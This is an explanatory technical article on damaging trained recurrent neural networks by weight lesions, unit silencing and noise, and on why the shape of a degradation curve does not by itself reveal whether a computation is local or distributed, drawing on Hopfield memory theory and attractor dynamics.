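# Damaging trained recurrent networks: what weight lesions, silenced units and injected noise show about distributed and local computation

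## Recurrent networks and the ways to damage them

In a recurrent neural network, units feed back on one another, so the network's present state depends on its past states. Engineers use these networks to process data that arrive in sequence. Neuroscientists train them on tasks they might otherwise give to an animal, then study the trained networks as models of brain circuits. In both cases, training a network to do a task doesn't explain how the network does it. One way to find out is to damage part of the trained network and measure what goes wrong.

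The method comes from neurology, where researchers have long used the effects of brain injury as evidence about the healthy brain. In 1989 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged an artificial network trained to read and obtained errors like those of people with acquired dyslexia. They cut connections, removed units and added noise to the units' activity, all in the same model (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020, *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*). Researchers still use those operations and a few more. They plot performance against the amount of damage, and many interpret a gradual decline as a sign that the computation is spread over many units, and a sudden collapse as a sign that a few units perform it.

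### The network and a simple task

At time step $t$ a network of $N$ units has a state $h_t$, a list of $N$ numbers, one per unit. In the version that Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, use, the state moves forward by the rule

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,h_t + \gamma f(W h_t + W_{in} u_t + b)$$

and a readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities, gives the output:

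$$z_t = W_{out} h_t$$

The matrix $W$ holds the recurrent weights, and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. $W_{in}$ weights the input $u_t$, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each unit's input. The activation function $f$ transforms each unit's summed input nonlinearly. For example, tanh flattens large values. The number $\gamma$ sets how far the state moves in one step. Eckstein and Srinivasan mostly use $\gamma = 0.2$. With $\gamma = 1$, the old state affects the new one only through $W$.

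The one-bit flip-flop is a convenient task. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, trained 50-unit networks on it, each with 2,500 recurrent weights, 100 input weights and 50 readout weights. One input channel carries "set" pulses and the other "reset" pulses. The output must go high after a set pulse and low after a reset pulse, and hold that value until a pulse of the other kind arrives. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes a version with a single channel, where the sign of the pulse gives the new value. Between pulses, the input carries no information about the last pulse, so the network must keep the bit in its state through feedback alone.

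### Resting states

A fixed point is a state that the network's update rule maps to itself, so without new input, a network that reaches it stays there. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Under noise, the network stays near an attractor for long periods, but occasionally a large enough fluctuation drives it out.

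A single unit can show this. With $\gamma = 1$, tanh as the activation function, no bias and a weight of 2 from the unit onto itself, the rule is $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$. The fixed points are 0 and roughly ±0.96. The state goes to +0.96 from any positive start and to −0.96 from any negative start, so the point at 0 is unstable. The unit can therefore store one bit, which a strong pulse can flip by pushing the state across zero and a weak pulse cannot. Larger trained networks often store bits in the same way, using many units together. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), found eight attractors in a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, one for each combination. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), trained a network to store two bits and found its four attractors in the plane of two collective variables, each a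 weighted sum over all the units. Not every network uses a fixed point for each stored value, since one of Jarne and Laje's flip-flop networks held "high" as a fixed point and "low" as a steady oscillation.

To hold a graded value, such as a position, a network needs a continuum of resting states, the simplest of which is a line attractor. Khona and Fiete point out that in a network of linear units, feedback must exactly cancel the natural decay of activity along the line, which takes fine tuning. If feedback is one per cent too weak, the stored value decays with a time constant about a hundred times the unit's own, and if it is one per cent too strong, the value grows. Training tends to produce only an approximation of this balance. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires two stored values and therefore a plane instead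 of a line. They found a sheet of very slow states with only two true fixed points on it, though the drift hardly mattered over a trial of some thirty seconds.

When a test slightly disturbs a network's state, separate attractors remove the disturbance completely. A line attractor removes only the part that points away from the line. The part along the line remains, so small errors add up.

### The forms of damage

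Each form of damage is an operation on the equation above, and a single number sets its severity.

| Damage | Operation | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lesion | Multiply each $W_{ij}$ by 0 with probability $q$, otherwise by 1 | Once per lesion |
| Weight noise | Add to each $W_{ij}$ a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ | Once per lesion |
| Silencing | Hold $h_j$ at 0, or at another constant, for the chosen units | Choice of units, once per lesion |
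| Activity noise | Add a Gaussian number of variance $\sigma^2$ to each unit, inside or outside $f$ | At every time step |
| Input noise | Add a Gaussian number of variance $\sigma^2$ to each component of $u_t$ | At every time step |
| Weight scaling | Replace $W$ by $sW$, with $0 < s < 1$ | None |

Running the same trial twice shows what the last column means. After a weight lesion, weight noise, silencing or scaling, the second run repeats the first exactly. The damaged network is a new network with its own resting states, and any error the damage causes recurs at every step. Under activity or input noise, the trained weights are unchanged and the two runs differ, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel over time.

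Guest and colleagues note that modellers normally spare the biases, because a bias sets a unit's threshold and so governs what the network does without input. They add that removing a unit amounts to cutting all its outgoing connections. In a recurrent network, these include the connections to the readout, which an experimenter may want to keep. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes one test that zeroes a unit's whole state and another that zeroes only its output to other recurrent units. The second test separates the unit's effect on the dynamics from its direct effect on the readout. Input noise enters only through $W_{in}$, so it pushes the state in far fewer directions than noise on every unit does.

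In the multiplicative variant of weight noise, the disturbance grows with the size of the weight. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses it for language models partly because it gives smooth dose-response curves. This is reasonable when the aim is to model mild and severe impairment, but some of the smoothness comes from the experimenter's choice of noise, so one should hesitate to attribute all of it to the network. Guest and colleagues tested directly whether different forms of damage have the same effect within one network.

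### Drawing a degradation curve

To get one point on the curve, an experimenter trains a network, checks that it performs the task, damages it at some level, say $q = 0.05$, and scores it on a fixed set of trials. A single lesion gives an unreliable score because the result depends on which weights it removes. In a matrix of 2,500 weights, two random lesions at that level remove about 125 weights each and have only about six in common, so one may hit connections that the task needs while the other misses them. Guest and colleagues therefore call for averaging the score over many lesions of the same network at every level, each starting from the intact weights. (Scaling needs no such repeats, since a given $s$ always produces the same network.) Chance also affects training, so the whole procedure has to be repeated on several networks that started from different random weights.

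Jarne and Laje plotted such a curve for ten networks of 50 units that had learned to output the logical AND of two pulses. They removed weights in order, starting with the smallest. The output had clearly deteriorated once 14% of the weights (about 350) were gone, and the networks no longer worked at 20% (about 500). The paper's title calls this graceful degradation. A reader who looked only at the stretch between 14% and 20% might well call it abrupt failure, since neither term defines how steep a decline must be to count as abrupt.

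Averaging across networks can also make performance appear to decline gradually when each network fails abruptly. If twenty networks each collapse completely at a different level of damage, with these levels evenly spaced between 10% and 30%, their mean score falls in small, regular steps across that range. The plot should therefore show individual curves, or at least the spread of scores at each level.

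A targeted lesion needs a comparison lesion, because if silencing ten selected units ruins performance, silencing any ten might have done so too. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* uses the average over five random choices of units as its control. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares intact, randomly lesioned and selectively lesioned language models to separate the effect of losing particular parameters from that of losing parameters in general. Even when both lesions silence the same number of units, the selected units may be more active or have larger weights, so a stricter control would match those properties as well.

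A lesion test should keep everything except the damage constant. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) reports lesions to a new recurrent design called FRANK, scored on sequences of the length used in training so that longer, harder sequences could not account for the errors. With 10% of all weights zeroed at random, a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), a standard design, kept 99.6% accuracy and FRANK kept 65.6%. The GRU was more robust at that level, but we can't tell from one level whether its accuracy would fall gradually or steeply with more damage.

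Eckstein and Srinivasan trained networks with noise inside the activation function and found that many performed best at a nonzero level of noise, often close to the training level. Removing the noise from such a network is itself a disturbance, and error first falls and then rises as noise increases from zero. Experiments that inject noise therefore need to check whether zero noise is the right baseline.

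### How the measure shapes the curve

The same damage can look gradual or abrupt depending on how performance is measured. Suppose a flip-flop network should output +1, and a trial counts as correct if the output is above zero. Increasing damage lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1. The squared error rises steadily, from 0.09 to 0.25, 0.49, 0.81 and 1.21, but accuracy stays at 100% for the first four levels of damage and drops to zero at the fifth.

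Reaction time shows the damage in a third way. If the output rises exponentially from 0 towards a final value $a$, and the response occurs when the output crosses 0.5, the crossing takes 0.69 time constants when $a = 1$, 1.79 when $a = 0.6$ and 3.93 when $a = 0.51$. When $a = 0.5$, the output never crosses. Responses slow down well before any are missing, and an experimenter who averages only the trials with a response will miss the worst of the damage.

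Scores that require several correct parts exaggerate the drop further. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) shows for language models that if each of $k$ parts is right with probability $s$, the share of items with every part right is $s^k$. In a flip-flop task with ten independent switches, about 90% of trials would be fully correct if each switch were right 99% of the time, 60% at 95%, and 11% at 80%.

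Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, saw the effect in image classifiers that were losing an old task because of new training rather than a lesion. Accuracy on the old classes fell to near zero within a few passes through the new data, while measures of how close the correct class came to being the top prediction declined over many passes. In their worked example, two models both misclassify an image, so accuracy is zero for each. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.48, against 0.49 for the top prediction, while the other gives the correct class 0.05.

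Some jumps in performance remain under a continuous measure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the scores of models trained on addition from different random starts fell into two clusters, which remained when a continuous error replaced the all-or-nothing score. Researchers who see a sharp drop in accuracy should therefore plot the results again with a graded measure before attributing the drop to the network's internal organisation.

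### Contributing and being dispensable

How many units contribute to a computation is one question, and how many the network can lose is another. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, give a measure for each side of a closely related distinction. Let $Y$ be the quantity of interest, $X_1,\dots,X_n$ the units, and $I$ the mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their degree of redundancy adds up what each unit reveals about $Y$ by itself; their degree of vulnerability adds up what each unit reveals that all the others together do not:

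$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)} \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_j I(X_j;Y \mid X_{-j})}{I(X;Y)}$$

Here $X_{-j}$ means every unit except $j$. Three units are enough to show all four combinations of contribution and loss.

- One unit contributes and the network cannot lose it. Unit 1 holds the bit and the other two have nothing to do with it ($\bar r = \bar v = 1$).
- One unit contributes and the network can lose it. All three hold the same bit, and the readout takes it from unit 1, switching to a spare if unit 1 falls silent ($\bar r = 3$, $\bar v = 0$).
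- All three contribute and the network can lose none. The bit is 1 when an odd number of units is on, so any two of them leave it completely undetermined ($\bar r = 0$, $\bar v = 3$).
- All three contribute and the network can lose any one. To store a number $Y$ from 0 to 2, let the units hold $R$, $R+Y$ and $R+2Y$, where $R$ is random and each sum is the remainder after division by 3. No unit alone reveals anything about $Y$, and any two give it exactly ($\bar r = \bar v = 0$).

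Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), observe that most theories with a dedicated unit for each word or object also assume several redundant copies of that unit. These local theories therefore predict that a network will keep working after it loses one copy. Redundancy, where some units can do the work of others, thus does not prove that computation is distributed, with many units contributing and none contributing much more than the rest.

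The number of units that store a memory can also differ from the number of activity patterns that store it. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a linear network that must reproduce a number after a delay. When they penalise large weights, the best solution is a single persistent pattern of activity, with weights $W = \alpha cc^\top$ and $\alpha$ just below 1 for all but short delays. When they penalise activity instead, the best solutions use many patterns, roughly a chain along which the signal grows until readout. But a single pattern can occupy any number of units. If $c$ points along unit 1, that unit provides all the feedback that sustains the memory; if $c$ spreads evenly over 100 units, each provides a hundredth of it. The two networks store the number equally well, but silencing unit 1 destroys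 the memory in the first and weakens the feedback by one per cent in the second.

### The traditional inference

The usual argument is that distributing a computation makes a network robust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains that many units and connections each do a little of the processing, so a network will often keep working after it loses some of them. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives the same reason why concepts that occupy many units resist damage. Experimenters then reason in reverse, inferring that a computation is distributed if the network fails gradually and local if it fails suddenly.

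The way performance declines under damage does not by itself show whether a code is local or distributed. The three-unit parity code stores its bit across all three units, yet losing any one of them destroys it. A strictly local code can also decline gradually. Plaut and McClelland describe a model of reading with one unit for each word, in which removing the unit for "time" leaves the model unable to recognize "time" as a word. Removing a tenth of such units at random removes about a tenth of the vocabulary, so the average score falls in a straight line as more units are removed.

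A further premise is that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before, which Farah called the locality assumption in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994). This is hard to accept in a recurrent network without testing it, because the remaining units received input from the removed ones, and their own activity may already have changed one time step after the lesion.

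## What theory predicts about gradual and sudden failure

Because of this feedback, the effect of a lesion is hard to predict from the number of weights or units it removes. Physicists and mathematicians have calculated this effect exactly or almost exactly for a few simple networks. Several of these networks fail abruptly even though they spread their computation as evenly as possible.

### Cutting weights in an associative memory

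A Hopfield network, a design from 1982, stores patterns of activity as attractors. Each of its $N$ units is either +1 or −1, and at each update a unit takes the sign of its summed input. To store $K$ random patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^K$, the Hebb rule sets

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{K} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu$$

so every pattern leaves a trace on every weight. If the load $\alpha = K/N$ is low, a network that starts from a corrupted pattern returns to the correct one, or very close to it.

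Suppose the network is in pattern 1, and a lesion has cut each weight with probability $q$. About $(1-q)N$ weights onto a unit survive. Each pushes the unit towards its correct value with strength $1/N$, which gives a total signal of $1-q$. The other patterns contribute terms of random sign, whose sum has variance $(1-q)\alpha$. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{(1-q)\,\alpha}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{\alpha}}$$

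Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, use this ratio to calculate the expected overlap with the stored pattern after one update, $m = \mathrm{erf}\sqrt{(1-q)/2\alpha}$, where $q$ is the fraction of weights removed and $\alpha$ is the load. An overlap of 1 means that every unit is right, and 0 means that half are wrong. At a load of 0.05, the expected share of wrong units is about 0.0004% in the intact network, 0.08% with half the weights removed, 2.3% with 80% removed, and 7.9% with 90% removed.

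Feedback adds to this slow decline, because units that are wrong after one update send wrong signals at the next. If a share $\delta$ of the units is wrong, the signal falls to $1-2\delta$ times its original strength while the noise stays as strong as before. At 90% damage, if the noise stayed independent of the errors, the share of wrong units would rise from 7.9% to 11.7% to 13.9% and settle at about 19%. In a fully connected network the noise isn't independent, since a unit's error comes back to it through the units it feeds, and the errors can keep growing instead of levelling off. Derrida (1988), in *Introduction to Neural Network Models*, describes how the overlap drops from roughly 0.95, where only one unit in forty is wrong, to 0 as the load passes about 0.14, and the network loses all its patterns at once.

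Cutting weights has much the same effect as adding patterns, because the ratio depends only on $\alpha/(1-q)$. By this argument, a network with a load of 0.05 should work almost perfectly until a lesion has removed about 64% of its weights, and then collapse.

In Bhattacharjee and Martin's analysis, adding independent noise to the weights acts like storing extra patterns, and noise with the same variance as the weights doubles the load. A network at a load of 0.05 would move to 0.10, still below the point of collapse. *Neural networks with nonlinear synapses and a static noise* had already added such noise, and the random decay of synapses, to the theory in 1986. Even keeping only the sign of each weight leaves 64% of the capacity. Capacity is also proportional to the number of surviving connections in "modern" Hopfield networks, where a single weight can join three or more units.

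The figure of 64% is only approximate, and the reason is instructive. Independent cuts destroy the symmetry $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$, and *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017) points out that without symmetry there is no energy function, on which the standard calculation relies. Derrida, Gardner and Zippelius (1987), in *An Exactly Solvable Asymmetric Neural Network Model*, solved the opposite extreme, a network where each unit has far fewer than $\log N$ incoming connections. The chains of connections leading to a unit then almost never share a member, an error almost never finds its way back, and the assumption of independent noise becomes exact. With $\alpha$ now counting patterns per connection, the overlap settles where

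$$m = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(m\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{2\alpha}}\right)$$

and it reaches zero continuously, when $\alpha/(1-q) = 2/\pi \approx 0.64$. Starting from $\alpha = 0.2$, the overlap is 0.97 before any further cutting, 0.79 with half the connections gone, 0.62 with 60% gone, 0.44 with 65% gone and zero from 69% onwards.

The same learning rule gives a sudden jump in the fully connected network and a continuous but steepening decline in the very sparse one. Both networks spread each pattern over all their connections, but they differ in how errors circulate. The fully connected network with a load of 0.05 becomes sparser and less symmetric as the lesion grows, so its real threshold probably lies between 64% and 92%.

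### How few connections are enough

Biswas and Venkatesh (1990), in *The Devil and the Network*, set out to prove or refute what they called a folk theorem, that damage to its components does little to a neural network's computation. They imagined a devil snipping the connections of a Hopfield network at random, and asked how many random patterns it could still hold if it had to correct a share $\rho$ of wrong units in a single update. For large networks the answer is

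$$K_{\max} = \frac{(1-2\rho)^2\,(1-q)N}{2\ln\left[(1-q)N^2\right]}$$

For 10,000 units and $\rho = 0$, the formula gives 271 patterns with all connections in place, 141 with half of them, 31 with a tenth and about four with a hundredth. Biswas and Venkatesh call this graceful degradation. They say catastrophic failure occurs when each unit keeps fewer than about $\ln N$ of its $N$ connections, or about nine of 10,000 in this case.

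Capacity degrades gracefully, but experimenters who draw degradation curves don't usually measure it. They usually store a fixed number of patterns, cut connections, and test recall. Biswas and Venkatesh define capacity as the load below which the probability of recalling every pattern correctly tends to 1 as the network grows, and above which it tends to 0. A very large network whose load matches the 141 patterns of the example would pass this test until the devil had cut half its connections, and then fail it. The same theorem thus predicts a gradual decline in capacity and a sudden failure of recall. The failure is sudden partly because the test counts one wrong unit in one pattern as a failure.

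The theorem also assumes that the patterns are arbitrary. Suppose an adversary divides the 10,000 units into two halves and cuts every connection between them. For arbitrary patterns, the capacity is again 141, the same as after randomly cutting half the connections. But if the task only needs patterns that combine any stored left half with any stored right half, the connections between the halves aren't needed. Each half can learn its own 141 half-patterns, and the network holds about 20,000 combinations.

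### One large hole or many small ones

The networks discussed so far have no spatial layout, so a lesion can't be confined to one area. In *Patterns of damage in neural networks*, Ruppin and Reggia gave an associative memory a layout to compare focal and diffuse lesions. A focal lesion silences a patch of neighbouring units, while a diffuse lesion silences the same number of scattered units. The network had 1,600 units on a square sheet with its opposite edges joined, and it stored 20 patterns. Each unit had 60 incoming connections, which came mostly from nearby units in the most local version of the network. Ruppin and Reggia scored only the surviving units.

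A focal lesion deprives its neighbours of input, so a border of working but impaired units forms around the hole. If the border has a fixed width, its area grows with the circumference of the hole, and therefore with the square root of the lesion's area $s$. Averaged over the survivors in a network of $A$ units, performance is about

$$P(s) \approx P(0) - \frac{k\sqrt{s}}{A - s}$$

where $k$ depends on the width of the border and how badly its units perform. With $k = 5$, which matched the simulations of the most locally connected network well, silencing 100 units costs 0.03 of overlap, 400 units 0.08, 900 units 0.21 and 1,225 units 0.47. The loss is slow at first and steep at the end, because the impaired border makes up a growing share of what is left. The formula also implies that removing the same fraction from a network four times as large does half the harm.

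Diffuse lesions always did more harm than a single focal lesion of the same size. Scattered losses remove a few inputs from nearly every surviving unit, while a focal lesion leaves distant units unaffected. Long, thin lesions did slightly more harm than square ones. Splitting a focal lesion into several smaller ones had a larger effect than changing its shape, and once the total reached 512 units, many small lesions could do more harm than fully scattered damage.

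Ruppin and Reggia were interested in multi-infarct dementia, in which many small strokes accumulate. In the journal version, *Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory* (1995), they note that cognitive impairment in these patients tracks the amount of metabolically impaired tissue better than the amount of destroyed tissue, as a model with an impaired border would predict. Their comparison favours focal lesions because they left the silenced units out of the score. A task that needed an output from every part of the sheet would count the silenced region as a loss.

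### A switch that all units share

Associative memories have many attractors and a lot of crosstalk. A simpler network shows a threshold without either. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study networks whose weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, $W_{ij} = m_i n_j / N$, so that recurrent activity varies along a single direction. In the plainest case every weight is $g/N$. All units then receive the same recurrent input, and once any initial differences have died away they share a single state $\kappa$. If a lesion silences a fraction $q$ of them, the feedback loses that fraction of its terms:

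$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + g(1-q)\tanh\kappa$$

The first term is the units' natural decay, with time constant $\tau$, and the second is feedback. Near zero, $\tanh\kappa$ is almost equal to $\kappa$, so feedback beats decay if $g(1-q)$ exceeds 1. The network then stores a bit in one positive and one negative resting state, like the single tanh unit described earlier. For $g = 1.5$, silencing moves these states as follows:

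| Fraction silenced, $q$ | Feedback, $g(1-q)$ | Memory state, $\kappa$ | Time constant of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | ±1.29 | 1.7 τ |
| 0.10 | 1.35 | ±1.06 | 2.1 τ |
| 0.20 | 1.20 | ±0.79 | 3.1 τ |
| 0.30 | 1.05 | ±0.39 | 10.6 τ |
| 0.32 | 1.02 | ±0.25 | 26 τ |
| 1/3 or more | 1.00 or less | none | – |

Without noise, an experimenter who reads out only the sign of $\kappa$ sees perfect memory until a third of the units are silent, and no memory after that. But the value of $\kappa$ falls from the start, and falls faster near the threshold. The time the network needs to recover from a small disturbance (last column) also rises well before the memory disappears. Noise would therefore begin to flip the bit at lower levels of damage, and accuracy would fall more gradually.

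Although no unit matters more than any other here, the network fails at a threshold, when the fraction of silenced units reaches $q = 1 - 1/g$. This threshold depends on how much surplus feedback the network has, not on the number of units. With $g = 1.1$ the memory disappears when 9% of the units are silent, and with $g = 4$ it lasts until 75% are.

Herbert and Ostojic cut weights at random instead of silencing units and found the same factor. The matrix's one large eigenvalue, which corresponds to $g$, shrinks in proportion to the share of weights kept. Cutting also adds many small random eigenvalues, but in their basic network these shrink as the network grows. They also built a network with 90% of its connections missing that could still detect whether a fluctuating input was strong on average. This is limited evidence of robustness, because they chose the remaining weights to keep the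 large eigenvalue well above 1. Without that correction, thinning the connections shifted the network's decision threshold before it destroyed the switch, and the network began to give positive responses to inputs that were too weak.

### A graded memory in exact balance

Now replace $\tanh$ with a straight line and set $g = 1$, which gives a line attractor in exact balance. After silencing,

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + (1-q)\kappa = -q\kappa$$

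and the stored value decays with time constant $\tau/q$. For units with $\tau = 10$ milliseconds, this comes to one second when 1% of them are silent and 100 milliseconds when 10% are.

As before, each unit supplies an equal share of the feedback. But this memory has no threshold, since it starts to drift with the first silenced unit. How bad the drift looks depends on the delay before the test. With 1% of units silent, 90% of the stored value remains after 100 milliseconds and 37% after a second. With 10% silent the figures are 37% and practically nothing. (Some circuits include a mechanism by which the surviving neurons make up for lost ones. This one has none.)

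Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem. Its general form concerns the eigenvalues of the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that gives the effect of a small displacement of each unit on the rate of change of every unit. A right eigenvector $v$ is a pattern of displacement that grows or shrinks at rate $\lambda$ without changing shape. The matching left eigenvector $u$ gives the amount that a displacement of each unit contributes to that pattern. If damage changes $J$ by a small $\Delta J$, then the eigenvalue shifts by

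$$\delta\lambda \approx \frac{u^\top \Delta J\, v}{u^\top v}$$

To derive this, we expand $(J+\Delta J)(v+\delta v) = (\lambda+\delta\lambda)(v+\delta v)$, drop the products of two small terms, and multiply from the left by $u^\top$. The terms in $\delta v$ cancel because $u^\top J = \lambda u^\top$.

Along a line attractor $\lambda$ is zero, and almost any damage shifts it. At a separate attractor every eigenvalue is negative. In the undamaged switch above, the eigenvalue is −0.61 in units of $1/\tau$, so a shift of 0.01 changes the speed of recovery by less than 2% and moves the resting state slightly. The memory disappears only once damage has raised an eigenvalue to zero, which is why separate attractors fail at a threshold.

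The formula also shows when spreading a computation across units protects it. In the linear memory with 100 units, each weight is 1/100. If independent noise changes every weight by about 1% of its size, the errors largely cancel, and the eigenvalue typically shifts by 0.0001. The memory then lasts on the order of 100 seconds. If a single unit holds the memory through a weight of 1 onto itself, the same relative noise shifts the eigenvalue by about 0.01, and the memory lasts about a second. But if damage weakens every weight by the same 1%, the errors do not cancel, and the eigenvalue shifts by 0.01 in both networks. In strongly asymmetric networks, $u$ and $v$ can be nearly perpendicular, which makes the denominator $u^\top v$ small and magnifies the effect of any damage.

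Noise in the activity averages out similarly. According to Khona and Fiete, the variance of drift along a line attractor is proportional to elapsed time divided by the number of units.

### What is left of a damaged line attractor

Theorists have asked what a line attractor turns into when its balance is slightly off. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, begin with two units that inhibit each other:

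$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + [1 - w x_2]_+ \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + [1 - w x_1]_+$$

The brackets mean that negative values count as zero. With $w = 1$, every point on the segment $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is a resting state, and the eigenvalue is 0 along the segment and −2 across it. If $w$ is slightly below 1, the eigenvalue along the segment becomes negative and the state moves slowly to a single resting point in the middle. If $w$ is slightly above 1, the state moves slowly away from the middle until one unit has silenced the other. In both cases the set of resting states has changed completely, but the state still moves quickly onto something very like the old segment and then slowly along it.

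Ságodi and colleagues apply a theorem from dynamical systems theory to bounded continuous attractors. If such an attractor pulls in nearby states strongly enough, it survives any sufficiently small perturbation as a slow manifold close to the original. A slow manifold is a line, ring or sheet along which the state drifts. The average memory error after a time $t$ is at most $t$ times the greatest drift speed. For example, if the state on a ring never moves faster than 0.01° per step, the average error is at most 2.6° after 256 steps, the length of the trials on which they trained their networks.

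The error bound applies to short delays. Over long delays, the outcome depends on where the drift stops. When Ságodi and colleagues added weight noise to a six-unit ring attractor, the continuum of resting states broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated ones, with stable and unstable points alternating around the ring. If eight stable points are equally spaced, a stored direction drifts by at most 22.5°. The error then levels off with time, but a memory that was graded can hold only eight values. On some damaged rings the drift never stops, and the network eventually loses the stored direction.

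Trained networks tend to be in this condition before anyone damages them. Ságodi and colleagues trained several network designs to remember or update an angle, and every solution they found contained a ring-shaped slow manifold. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar result for a network that makes context-dependent decisions. The slow curve that earlier work had called a line attractor joins two stable fixed points through an unstable one. Sussillo and Barak's slow sheet is another case, from a network whose weights they also perturbed.

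Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, also found alternating stable and unstable points in GRUs and in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another standard design. They describe the continuum as shattered, whereas Ságodi and colleagues would call it an approximate continuous attractor. Gu and colleagues' alternative network divides each unit's input by a weighted sum of the network's activity. On a task that required holding an angle without input, this network learned a ring of mostly near-neutral points with very slow drift, while their GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn the task. The two descriptions are compatible, because many closely spaced points with slow drift between them work as well as a true continuum on a short task.

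The theorem guarantees survival under a "sufficiently small" perturbation, which in practice can be very small. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks on wiring diagrams of the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading. The trained networks held a heading to within 0.3° to 1.6° over 40 steps, and most met the study's preset criteria for a ring attractor. Scaling all weights up or down by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28°, and scaling by 2% raised it to between 21° and 51°, compared with 90° for guessing. A slow ring may well have survived in these networks despite the loss of accuracy.

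The effects of uniform scaling don't average out, so the eigenvalue formula predicts a strong effect. A strong effect is less expected for a ring. Khona and Fiete observe that classical ring attractors need weights with the right symmetry around the ring but don't depend on the weights' exact overall strength. The real wiring may lack this symmetry, and training may have compensated with a delicate balance of strengths.

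Yad and Nabila made the networks less sensitive to damage by adding noise to weights and activity during training. As the training noise rose from zero to its highest level, the error after weakening all weights by 5% fell from 67° to 22°, but the error of the undamaged networks rose from 0.6° to 21°. Damage made almost no difference at the highest noise level because the networks were already nearly as inaccurate without it. A flat degradation curve is therefore a sign of robust computation only if the undamaged network performs well.

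### The same curves from a single unit

The switch and the linear memory spread their work equally widely but fail differently. Networks that spread their work differently can also fail in the same way. For example, one unit can run the switch alone, through a weight of 1.5 onto itself, while 99 other units do nothing relevant. This unit follows the same equation as the 100-unit switch. If an experimenter scales down all the weights together, the two networks therefore have identical degradation curves, and both lose their memory when a third of the strength is gone. Weight scaling cannot distinguish a local computation from a distributed one in this case.

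Random silencing can distinguish the two switches, but averaging over lesions is misleading. With 20% of units silent, the distributed switch holds 0.79. The local switch holds 1.29 if its one important unit survives and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.03. With 30% silent, the averages are 0.39 for the distributed switch and 0.90 for the local one, and with 40% silent they are 0 and 0.77. The mean over many lesions therefore declines gradually in a straight line for the local computation and collapses for the distributed one, which is the reverse of the traditional inference.

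The shape of the curve thus depends on the dynamics as well as on how widely the computation is spread. In this example, the spread affects how much the results vary between lesions of the same size. The distributed switch gives the same result whichever twenty units are silenced, while the local switch works normally after four in five such lesions and loses its memory completely after the rest.

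## Cutting and disturbing weights

Theorists chose the weights of the networks in the previous section, so they could calculate the effects of damage. In networks whose weights came from training, experimenters have added noise to the weights, cut them in order of size or at random, and changed them in patterns that involve every weight at once. The results vary widely. Removing the smallest fifth of the weights made the networks in one study fail but left performance unchanged in another.

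### Noise on a graded memory

Sussillo and Barak added fixed Gaussian noise to the recurrent weights of their 100-unit averaging network. The network receives a pulse between −1 and 1 every 5 to 30 seconds and outputs the mean of the last two pulses. They made 50 noisy copies of the network at each noise level, from $10^{-7}$ to 0.1, and tested every copy on 1,000 examples. They examined one level, a standard deviation of 0.006, in detail. If the trained weights had a spread of about 0.1, which is common for 100 units before training, this noise was about 6% of a typical weight.

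The intact network had a mean squared error of about $10^{-7}$. With the noise, the error averaged less than 0.01, far below the 0.17 that a network would get by always outputting zero. Most of the error came from drift between pulses. The sheet of slow states stayed in roughly the same place, but the network's state moved faster everywhere on it, and a fixed point appeared away from the sheet.

The eigenvalue formula predicts about this much drift. If the left and right eigenvectors are parallel, independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight shifts the eigenvalue by about $\sigma$, regardless of the number of units. The units' time constant is one second here, so a shift of 0.006 makes the stored value decay or grow, depending on its sign, with a time constant of 1/0.006, or about 167 seconds. Over a gap of 17.5 seconds, midway between the shortest and the longest, the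 value changes by about 10%. The mean of two random pulses has an average square of 1/6, so the squared error should be about $0.105^2/6 \approx 0.002$, or 0.005 after the longest gap.

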